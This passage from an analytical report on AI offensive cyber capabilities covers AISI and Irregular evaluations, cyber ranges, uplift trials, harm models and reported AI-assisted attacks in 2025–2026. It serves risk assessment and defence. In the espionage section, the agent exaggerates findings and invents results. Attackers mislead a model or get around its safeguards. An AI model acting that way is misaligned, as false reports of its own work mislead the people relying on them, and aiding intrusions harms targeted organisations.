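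Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not say whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did so for five, and also for the sixth once AISI removed the limit on tokens, the small pieces of text in which models read and write.

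A logistic curve can show where success begins to decline only if the model fails some tasks. If it fails almost none, a horizon of 20 hours fits the results about as well as one of 200 hours. AISI gets measurable failures by capping each attempt at 2.5 million tokens and using a simple scaffold. These limits keep results comparable over time, but they also make the published horizons understate what the models can do. The cap may also make growth look slower than it is, since AISI finds that newer models benefit more from larger token budgets.

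The data on how long the tasks take humans is also weak. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few timed results for the six longest tasks, which have the most influence on the newest models' horizons. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which suggests that the trend does not depend on any single model. This check does not test whether the trend depends on the choice of tasks.

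Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used METR's method to make a separate estimate, drawing on 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus found that GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of about 30 seconds in 2019, while Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had reached roughly three hours by early 2026. That is about eight and a half doublings in seven years, with most of the acceleration after 2024.

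| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR, software engineering since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The recent estimates agree fairly well, given that the teams used different tasks and different success rates. The estimates are not fully independent, because the teams used the same kind of curve and many of the same models. Ten experts is also a small number for setting the length of 291 tasks.

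When Lyptus raised the token budget from two million to ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the recent growth rate Lyptus reports, the same gain would otherwise take about ten months. An attacker with enough patience and money can therefore be most of a year ahead of the published trend.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the attacker has to link many steps to reach a goal, and a wrong choice can waste hours.

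AISI's early ranges were "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network, and "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which operates physical machinery. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model began with access to them. AISI had planted a route for the model to find.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With ten million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps on the company network and Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. The best single run reached step 22, which is more than two thirds of the steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about six hours to get that far and 14 hours to finish, because the later steps take much longer. On the industrial system, the newest models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps.

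In the same experiments, performance rose *log-linearly* with the number of tokens. Each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps. Going from ten million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. With the maximum gain, a model that averaged ten steps at ten million tokens would average about 16 at 100 million, and would need a billion to average about 22. The returns diminish, but the researchers found no point at which more tokens stopped helping.

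Using more tokens takes no security knowledge, so an unskilled attacker can buy a better result just as an expert can. As prices fall, more people will be able to afford the larger token budgets.

Two months after the newest of those seven models came out, Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", the company network, in three of ten attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, and also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten. With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could be chance, but the first completions of "Cooling Tower" suggest a real improvement. Developers can evidently make a model more dangerous without renaming it, so a test of one version may soon be out of date.

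AISI does not release its ranges, which helps to prevent contamination but leaves outsiders unable to repeat the tests. Liu, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University (2026) released theirs in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, which has eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines, along with 15 real web applications containing 110 vulnerabilities. Some of the networks include antivirus software, decoy machines or a monitoring operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour.

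GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, did best of the six systems that Liu and colleagues tested. It solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks that begin inside a network. More specific hints raised those rates to 33.0% and 46.3%. On the web tasks, the hints named the vulnerable pages and the type of flaw on each, so a good part of the difficulty was knowing where to look. The systems also set off decoys and left warning signs for defenders, and their results varied between runs.

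The same model sometimes completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack with a planted route and no defenders, but it failed most of the Fudan tasks. The tests also differ in budget and many other ways, so defences can't explain the whole gap. Still, completing a range doesn't mean a model can take over any network of similar size.

### Zero Energy

After Mythos Preview's success in April, AISI began building harder ranges. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

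The Zero Energy range follows many standard defensive practices. Its designers did threat modelling, which means working out in advance how an attacker might approach the network, and experts reviewed its security. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the accompanying technical report, describes the aim as testing whether models can find and exploit a path on their own in a network like this. The designers did not plant a way in, so nobody could be sure beforehand that one existed. A model that fails has therefore not necessarily missed something, as it would have on a range with a planted route.

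| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The medians are a better guide to what an attacker could expect than that run, which news reports emphasized. Only about two months after its predecessor's release, the newer model needed roughly a third of the time and 40% of the money that GPT-6 Astra did.

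Both Astra models went beyond applying known techniques by forming hypotheses about the network, testing them with experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before. This finding matters more than the speed, because defenders can prepare for known techniques by watching for them.

The perfect record is good evidence of reliability on this network. The true success rate could still be a little lower, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would succeed in 12 straight runs about one time in 20. A larger uncertainty is how many other well-defended networks would fall. All 23 successes came from the same network, and repeating the attack there would not reduce that uncertainty.

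The tests were run with the models' cyber safeguards off, so the results measure what the models can do. A member of the public using the released versions would face refusals and monitoring, but an attacker who stole a model or got around its safeguards would be closer to the test conditions.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a test in which automated security controls were running but no security team was watching. The paper notes that the test therefore cannot show whether the models would avoid detection or keep their access once somebody responded. The median run lasted 15 hours, which would give a team a long time to notice an intrusion, but it is uncertain whether they would. Astra's middling scores on Irregular's evasion tests are only indirect evidence about this.

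AISI also misconfigured the range, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. They had no login credentials, but they began in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one from the internet. The extra access is unlikely to explain the difference between the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had it too. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

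Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. This makes it simpler to explore, but it also removes some of the usual ways to break in, such as deceiving an employee. The models also had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and says GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

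AISI designed the Zero Energy range to remain difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time it was used. Comparing that result with AISI's expectations is more useful than comparing the five months of construction with the five-hour attack, as some coverage did, because building a range and attacking it are different tasks. There is no published result for a human team on the range. AISI has so far tested only OpenAI's models on it, so there are no equivalent scores for Anthropic's or Google's.

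### Real products with no planted flaws

Even in a well-built range, testers have assembled the network. Irregular's FrontierCyber instead uses real phones, routers, databases and web services with their normal defences in place, while trying to keep results as comparable as a benchmark's. The model gets no hint about where to look.

Each challenge has three fixed parts. The environment is the system under attack, including its version and settings. The objective is a concrete result, such as reading a phone's contacts. The configuration sets where the model starts and what tools, information and budget it has. The route from start to objective is not fixed. A hidden flag, or another marker that appears only when the attack has worked, confirms success.

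Challenges without a planted answer are harder to score. The author of a puzzle knows how hard its solution is, but nobody knows the easiest way into a current phone, or whether one exists. Irregular therefore predicts each challenge's difficulty from features such as the quality of the defences, the amount of earlier security research and the number of flaws an attacker would probably have to combine. It rates the challenges easy, medium, hard or elite, then revises the ratings after seeing what the models did.

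The revision is necessary but awkward, because when a model solves an elite challenge, either the model is very capable or the challenge was easier than predicted. Irregular has experts examine the model's method, and it draws conclusions from the whole set of challenges so that one bad prediction matters less. The result still depends more on judgement than a plain count of flags does.

Irregular also records partial progress. On one phone, for example, testers installed an app with a unique name that a web browser has no legitimate way to learn. If the name appears in the reasoning of a model attacking through the browser, the model has probably found a real leak, even if it never reaches the objective. A pass-or-fail score would count that run as a failure.

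FrontierCyber uses real products, so it has to change as vendors patch flaws and the vulnerabilities that models discover become public knowledge. Irregular freezes the challenges, software versions and scoring rules in a dated *snapshot*, but it still warns against comparing one model's June result with another's September result, because information published in between could have made the same challenge easier. To be compared, two models need to run on the same snapshot at the same time. FrontierCyber is therefore better suited to ranking current models than to tracking growth over a long period, as AISI's curve does, unless testers keep rerunning the old models.

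FrontierCyber is not saturated, since Astra solved none of its hardest challenges. But it shares Zero Energy's main omission, in that neither includes a defender who notices the attack and responds. Irregular suggests adding challenges in which the model must reach its objective without triggering alerts, and AISI is adding active defences to its ranges.

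## From test scores to expected harm

GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy network in all 12 of its completed runs, but that result is not enough to predict how many hospitals will lose patient records next year. That number also depends on who wants to attack hospitals, what holds them back now, whether they would use such a model, and how well hospitals defend themselves.

Threat modelling for AI misuse means filling in those details. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to write scenarios that specify the attacker, the flaws and techniques involved, the stages of the attack and the likely damage, and then to look for the stages where AI would help most. Without such a scenario, a developer can't tell whether a model with a higher test score would remove an obstacle that real attackers face.

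### What a score leaves out

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, object that many researchers treat success on a test as direct evidence of risk. Risk analysts normally identify a hazard, then estimate how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A benchmark identifies a hazard and helps estimate its frequency, because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works.

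According to Lukošiūtė and Swanda, whether attackers adopt a tool also depends on whether it lowers their costs, lets them hit many targets at once, is easy to use, and helps them avoid detection. The damage then depends on how capable and hostile the adopters are, whether the attack is new, and whether it brings in people who could not have attacked before.

The main example is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though language models write fluent emails very cheaply and ChatGPT had been released in November 2022. An industry group that counts phishing attacks recorded a sudden drop that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a free service for registering web addresses. The difficulty of writing emails probably never limited phishing. Some scammers may even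 prefer clumsy emails, because only the most gullible people reply to them. If so, testing how convincing AI-written emails are measures the wrong thing.

This evidence is old and concerns chatbots that could only write text. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also accept that adoption may be gradual. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is more recent and draws on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. It reports that until January 2026, people who already had skills mostly used AI in place of copied code and cheat sheets, while beginners got more out of ready-made scripts than out of AI. Large numbers of forum users then took up Claude for coding, though mainly for ordinary programming.

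The forums provide little evidence about organised crime groups or governments, which Hughes and colleagues left out. Anthropic has data on a different population, the people it found using its models in cyber operations. The share of them that Anthropic rated medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56% in under a year.

One reply to Lukošiūtė and Swanda is that a capability test can give some warning, whereas adoption becomes visible only once attackers have started. They are still right about what the test measures, and Swanda later helped write a more constructive answer to their objection.

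### Estimating the missing factors

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to connect benchmark scores to annual losses in dollars. In simplified form, their model is:

$$H=N\times f\times p\times d$$

Here $H$ is the expected harm per year, $N$ the number of attackers, $f$ the number of attempts each makes per year, $p$ the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $d$ the damage from a success. A model that doubles the number of attackers doubles the expected harm, even if no attacker becomes more skilled.

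The chance of success is itself a product, because an attack fails if any necessary step fails:

$$p=\prod_i P(s_i\mid s_{i-1})$$

Each term is the chance of completing a step, given success at the previous one. If an attack had ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, it would succeed 35% of the time. Raising each step to 95% would bring that to 60%. So a modest improvement at every step, which might look minor on a benchmark, can increase the number of successful attacks by about 70%.

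Murray and colleagues built nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. For each, they estimated the harm without AI from threat reports, past cases and expert review. They also estimated how each factor in that harm would change if attackers had an AI model that could complete tasks of a given difficulty on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, nine security experts gave estimates, then discussed and revised them. For the other scenarios, the team used language models to simulate the experts. They sampled thousands of values from these estimates to get a range for the total harm.

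With the AI of late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. None of the four factors was the main cause in every scenario. Expected harm fell in the espionage scenario and the scenario about ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute these decreases partly to the simulated experts, who thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers and often gave narrower ranges than the baseline.

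The simulated experts were generally more cautious than the human ones. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts expected much larger increases in harm, sometimes more than ten times as large. Such a large disagreement makes the estimates a weak basis for decisions, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make them. Good baseline data is also scarce, since attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. For now, the structure is the useful part, because two experts who disagree about the total can use it to find out which factor they disagree about.

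### Where an attack gets expensive

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that the main danger is that AI could sharply reduce the effort needed for the stages of an attack that have kept less skilled attackers out. One such stage is finding a zero-day, which can take specialists months.

The team first assembled a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians track inflation with a basket of goods. It drew on incident databases, expert advice and a catalogue by Google's threat intelligence group of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in attacks. It kept types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The paper refers to seven archetypes, but its main list has six: phishing, malware, denial of service (overloading a system until it stops responding), interception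 of traffic between two parties, SQL injection (an old way of attacking website databases) and zero-day attacks.

The team then carried out a *bottleneck analysis*. For each stage of each attack, it considered how much time, labour and expertise human attackers need, and how hard the stage is to repeat against many targets. A bottleneck is a stage difficult enough to hold up the whole attack, which also makes it a good place for defenders to intervene.

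The arithmetic is simple. Suppose an attack has four stages, with these invented costs:

| Stage | Original cost | If D becomes ten times cheaper | If C becomes ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| B | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| C | $90,000 | $90,000 | $9,000 |
| D | $5,000 | $500 | $5,000 |
| **Total** | **$100,000** | **$95,500** | **$19,000** |

Making stage D ten times cheaper lowers the total cost by only 4.5%, and even making it free would save the attacker only 5%. Making stage C ten times cheaper lowers the total by 81%. In general, if a stage accounts for a share $s$ of the total cost and becomes $k$ times cheaper, the total falls by a fraction $s(1-1/k)$.

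The value of an improvement also depends on which other stages have already become cheap. Once stage C costs $9,000, making stage D ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by another 24%. A capability can therefore become much more important within a year even if it has not improved.

Rodriguez and colleagues then worked with outside organisations to write 50 new challenges aimed at the bottlenecks. They avoided public puzzles to prevent contamination. The final step was to run a model on the challenges and combine the results into a score for how much the model lowers attackers' costs, giving more weight to common or critical attack stages.

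An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of the 50 challenges and none of the 12 hardest, though that result is now only of historical interest. It solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and about 6% of those on exploiting flaws. On Irregular's tests, Astra later did much better at exploiting flaws than at avoiding detection. The two test sets differ, but the weak point seems to have moved from exploitation to evasion, so defenders who rely on a bottleneck analysis from early 2025 could easily focus on the wrong stage.

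The framework was also only partly put into practice. Its reported results are mostly success rates, with a chart of where costs might fall, and converting a success rate into dollars or hours still takes judgement. The records of misuse came largely from Google's own model, so attackers who prefer other tools are harder to see.

### What people gain from a model

An *uplift study* measures how much more people achieve with an AI model than with the tools they already had. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design as a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI. This prevents the most skilled people from all choosing the same group.

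RAND, a US research organisation, ran the largest published trial of this kind for hacking, which AISI commissioned to study less skilled attackers. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. They recruited 157 people, from novices to the technically trained. Between September 2025 and January 2026, participants worked on three attack chains covering network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half could use leading AI models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the control group had no AI.

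The models made no clear difference to whether people completed a whole attack. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants, but the estimates across the trial were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, since the AI gave novices some basic skills or enough motivation to carry on.

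Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either, and they exclude everyone who failed. The models' refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and about a fifth of the AI group needed three or more follow-ups.

An insignificant result in a trial of this size is weak evidence that the true effect is zero. If each group had 40 novices, for example, and about half finished, chance could easily produce a 20-point gap in completion rates. The harder chains were even less informative, because a trial can't detect a difference between two groups that both score close to zero.

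Other studies have found mixed results on who benefits. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, 38 novices made 101 attempts at simple attack tasks, and those with AI-written code got nearly one step further on average. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports on a competition run by the training company Hack The Box. Elite teams with AI agents completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks as those without, but weaker teams with agents did worse than those without. This contradicts the tentative evidence from RAND's trial that novices gain most. However, teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, so the 120 that used them may have differed from the other 958 in many ways.

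RAND soon followed up its trial with *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process hung. People in the original trial had eight hours and a chatbot, and nearly all of them failed the harder challenges.

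Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install the agent can now carry out such attacks. This is likely, though they did not test it on novices. The follow-up changed both the model and the scaffold, so it doesn't show which made the difference. Nobody was defending the systems, and one model saved time and money by using progress that another had left behind on the target.

The trial took four months, and its results were published four months after it ended. By then, having a person ask a chatbot for advice, which is what the trial tested, was no longer the best way to use the technology. Uplift studies like this will probably always lag behind the models, but they can show where people give up, which agent tests can't.

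### The model or the system around it

In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue that the tests overstate harm and credit the model with work its scaffold does.

The evidence for overstated harm comes from a test of safeguards, in which a team made 225 automated attempts to get harmful answers from each of two older models. A language model judge scored Claude Sonnet 4 as compromised in 40% of the attempts. A person who read those answers found nothing that would help anyone cause harm. The judge had often counted a well-organised refusal as compliance. For GPT-4o, the judge's figure was 60.9% and the human reader's was 45.8%. The automated scores therefore made the difference between the models look much smaller than it was.

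Only one person checked the answers, and their individual decisions were not recorded. Three other automated graders, using a stricter published rubric, also scored GPT-4o much worse than Claude, but they rated 1.9% to 11.6% of Claude's answers harmful. The finding that GPT-4o did worse is therefore more reliable than Claude's score of zero harmful answers.

This criticism applies to tests in which a language model judges whether an answer is dangerous. It applies less to the cyber ranges and exploit benchmarks, where software checks whether the attack worked. Those tests can still exaggerate danger by leaving out defenders, but they don't count a refusal as a successful attack.

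Riegler and colleagues showed that a high score can come mostly from the scaffold around a model. They planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines. A small model with 1.2 billion parameters found all nine when it was given conventional security tools and hand-written test inputs. Without the hand-made parts, the same model could not trigger any of the flaws and correctly identified only two of the flawed lines.

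The team had refined the scaffold against these same nine flaws, and it acknowledges that one planted target proves little about other software. A strong model can succeed with much less scaffolding, as Mythos Preview did when it found its zero-days with a very simple scaffold. But scaffolds matter for strong models too. Riegler and colleagues cite a project called AgentFlow, which found that the same model's pass rate on a general benchmark ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the scaffold.

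A model and scaffold that work together in an attack are dangerous whichever one deserves the credit. Riegler and colleagues would agree, but they want whoever assembles the system to have a duty to assess it, because a developer's score is a lower bound that somebody else may exceed with a better scaffold. They accept that good scaffolds take expertise, and that restricting the strongest models therefore holds back ordinary attackers. They doubt that it holds back governments and organised criminals for long, especially once someone publishes a good scaffold.

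### Why cheaper attempts matter

Attacks can become more common even if no model does anything that skilled people could not already do. This is a good argument against concluding from the points above that test scores exaggerate the danger.

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* describes an assumption it calls *attacker scarcity*. A software company with 50 employees is reasonably safe from expert intruders today, even if its security is poor, because the experts have more valuable targets. If AI does the slow, specialised parts of the work, the same experts can attack many more companies. A person can still direct each attack, so tests that count only complete, unaided attacks will miss this kind of progress.

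In a 2025 paper written before Mythos Preview existed, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, put the economics in one line:

$$\text{value}=(\text{profit per victim}\times\text{number of victims})-\text{cost of the exploit}$$

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attacker makes $2 from each user of a program with 10,000 users, or $20,000 in total. If the exploit costs $50,000 to develop, an attacker seeking profit won't attack. If AI cuts that cost to $5,000, the attack makes a profit of $15,000, even though the flaw and the program are the same.

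This arithmetic has protected small programs more than their quality has. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with ten million, but not a thousand times less. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) applies the same reasoning to barely maintained infrastructure components, which attackers have mostly had no reason to study.

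Low success rates are also less reassuring when attempts are cheap. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* measures *expected cost per success*, the cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. On a challenge about a misused cryptographic scheme, one leading model succeeded 1.7% of the time at $3.81 per run, so a success cost about $224. On another, which involved moving between machines, it succeeded 4.16% of the time and a success cost about $965. A benchmark table would show both as near-failures. AISI advises calculating this measure at several token budgets, since a poorly chosen budget can make a task look more expensive than it is.

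This calculation works best when an attacker can fail in private, for example while searching a copy of a program for flaws. Against a live network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder. A company's security team might notice the second attempt, even if the attacker could easily afford fifty-nine at $3.81.

Comparisons with human prices need similar care. Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* (2026) describes a study by Irregular and the security company Wiz in which agents solved nine of ten realistic challenges for under $50 in model costs. The same work from human researchers would cost close to $100,000. The agents had clear targets, which real attackers often lack. The $100,000 figure also reflects what researchers are paid, and *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns against confusing a flaw's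 market price with the cost of producing it. It counts model use as only part of the cost of a finding, which also includes the hours people spend confirming the flaw, judging its impact and repairing it.

That extra work falls mainly on defenders. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw and doesn't have to repair it, while a maintainer has to sort through every report and fix the real flaws. Irregular argues more broadly that attackers can pick the weakest spot while defenders have to protect every spot. Irregular sells security testing, so it has some interest in raising alarm, but the argument holds without relying on the company's word. The argument shows that pressure on small targets should grow, but not by how much.

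How much harm cheap exploits add depends partly on what else attackers need. Criminals still have to turn access into money, and Hughes and colleagues found that administration and cashing out were already holding many of them back. Since January 2026, forum users have often announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. For them, cheap exploits may be like stage D in the table. Spies don't need to sell anything, so this limit doesn't protect their targets. Carlini and colleagues expected the models of 2025 to add little to what such well-funded attackers could already do, but later models have been much better at finding and exploiting flaws.

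## Attacks carried out with the help of AI

Until 2025, attackers mostly used language models as assistants. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe the documented uses as better phishing messages, faster malware development, translation, and research on targets. People still ran the attacks. Since then, an AI company and several governments have reported attacks in which AI agents did much of the work.

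### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used the company's coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic had detected the campaign in September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski call it the first publicly reported, largely autonomous attack on this scale outside a laboratory.

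The operators built a framework to coordinate the agent's work and misled the model about what the work was for. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, including finding and exploiting flaws, moving through networks and sorting stolen data. People stepped in at only a few decision points. The group broke into a small number of its targets.

Independent analysts found the technique less impressive than headlines suggested. They noted that the tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source, and that the coordination and volume of work were new. The agent also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its output by hand.

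The 80 to 90% figure is the share of the work the agent did, which may differ from how much easier it made the attack. If success depended on the few human decisions, the group still needed skilled people. The figure also comes from Anthropic's own records. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some AI companies warn about their own models partly to spread fear and attract investment. That suspicion is weaker here because Anthropic had to admit that spies had fooled its product.

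### The rise of autumn 2026

For much of 2026, officials expected a wave of AI-enabled attacks that had not yet arrived. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) covers August research which found that AI was making familiar methods faster and extending their scale, but not replacing them. On 22 September, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Martin reported that experts had still not seen a rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws being found.

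Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. This and the earlier statement can both be true, because attacks can increase considerably and still lag far behind the discovery of flaws. Investigators also need time to work out how an intrusion happened. Still, the evidence was recent, and "marked" does not specify the size of the rise.

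The NCSC's finding concerns *agentic offensive frameworks*, scaffolds that security professionals built to test defences with permission. Attackers have combined them with cheap open-weight models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. Organisations in several sectors reported incidents, and *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes consequences ranging from outages to compromised systems.

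The NCSC judged that these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. The weaknesses were already known, and the tools offered nothing that a typical attacker could not get elsewhere. Yet Martin reports that the agency also described the frameworks as "an uplift in capability". Both judgements make sense if the uplift comes from thoroughness. A person might check the most likely entry points and move on, while an agent can check everything a company has exposed to the internet. It may take minutes to find an access key that had gone unnoticed for years.

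The security company CrowdStrike has described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without telling it how. According to Johnson, the agent found and exploited a flaw in 90 minutes. The flaw was of a common, long-known type, so good routine security could have stopped the attack. But the attacker needed far less skill than the spies of 2025, who had built their own framework. The case fits an undated forecast for the period to 2027, in which the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI tools would enable more groups to carry out intrusions.

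The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on 5 December, describes AI-enabled campaigns that began in October or earlier. ("Super intelligence" is the term an executive order tells US agencies to use for AI.) The campaigns targeted organisations around the world in several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement. The FBI based its warning on victims' reports and its own investigations, and found that attackers had automated several phases of their intrusions, from reconnaissance to data theft.

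The FBI's warning does not establish how much damage the campaigns did. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI named neither the agencies attacked nor the people responsible, and announced no arrests. That same week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

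Other governments have linked AI to particular incidents. One framework, Artex, was reportedly behind an October intrusion at the European Commission. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that the British prime minister said an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had used AI, and that Canada said AI attacks had hit its digital infrastructure. These brief statements add little to what the NCSC and FBI found, because "used AI" could mean anything from a translated email to an agent that ran the whole intrusion.

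### Counting the breaches

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access to personal data in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It had received fewer than 200 a month from April to June, and 303 in September. October's rate was about 52 a day, roughly five times September's and 15 times the average for the previous fiscal year.

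Of the 830 October breaches, 588 affected fewer than 100,000 people and four affected more than ten million. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports six breaches of more than ten million people since April, so most of the largest breaches were reported in those 16 days.

These figures count reports rather than attacks. Companies must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, but the attackers may have got in much earlier. One attack on a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to file reports. The figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms, however, so the true number of breaches could be higher. The total of 260 million people affected since April, about twice Japan's population, counts many people more than once.

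The commission's figures do not separate attacks that used AI from the rest. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches are "thought to be" the work of attackers with AI tools. In *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, Lawson (2026) criticised commentators for combining separate reports, including those from Japan, into a single story about AI agents attacking everything. The NCSC and FBI warnings, which came after Lawson wrote on 23 October, make it more likely that AI contributed to the Japanese surge, but they do not show how many of the 830 cases involved it.

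Companies that investigate breaches also saw a rise. Reuters surveyed 16 cybersecurity, technology and insurance firms for Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Most reported large increases in October, and many put the rise between 30% and 100%. Kobie describes this as a doubling, which is the top of that range. The firms also used different baselines:

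| Firm | Incidents in October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Tripled | October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than doubled | 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% | October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Up 41% | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen | Up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos | No change | October 2025 |
| Huntress | No change | October 2025 |

Among the seven firms that compared their figures with October 2025, the median rise was 41%, which is large but much smaller than Japan's. Some firms also reported how many victims had asked for help. Those figures are less reliable, because a victim that one firm turns away will probably call another, so several firms may count the same breach. Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had between January and June.

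The rise may also have involved mostly routine attacks. Rapid7's count of severe incidents stayed level, while Sophos billed 23% more hours for the same number of incidents. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that Selena Larson of the security company Proofpoint saw many mistakes caused by AI and little evidence of greater sophistication. The largest Japanese breaches are still a reason for concern, because an unsophisticated attack on a company with millions of customers can expose all of their data.

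### Where the evidence comes from

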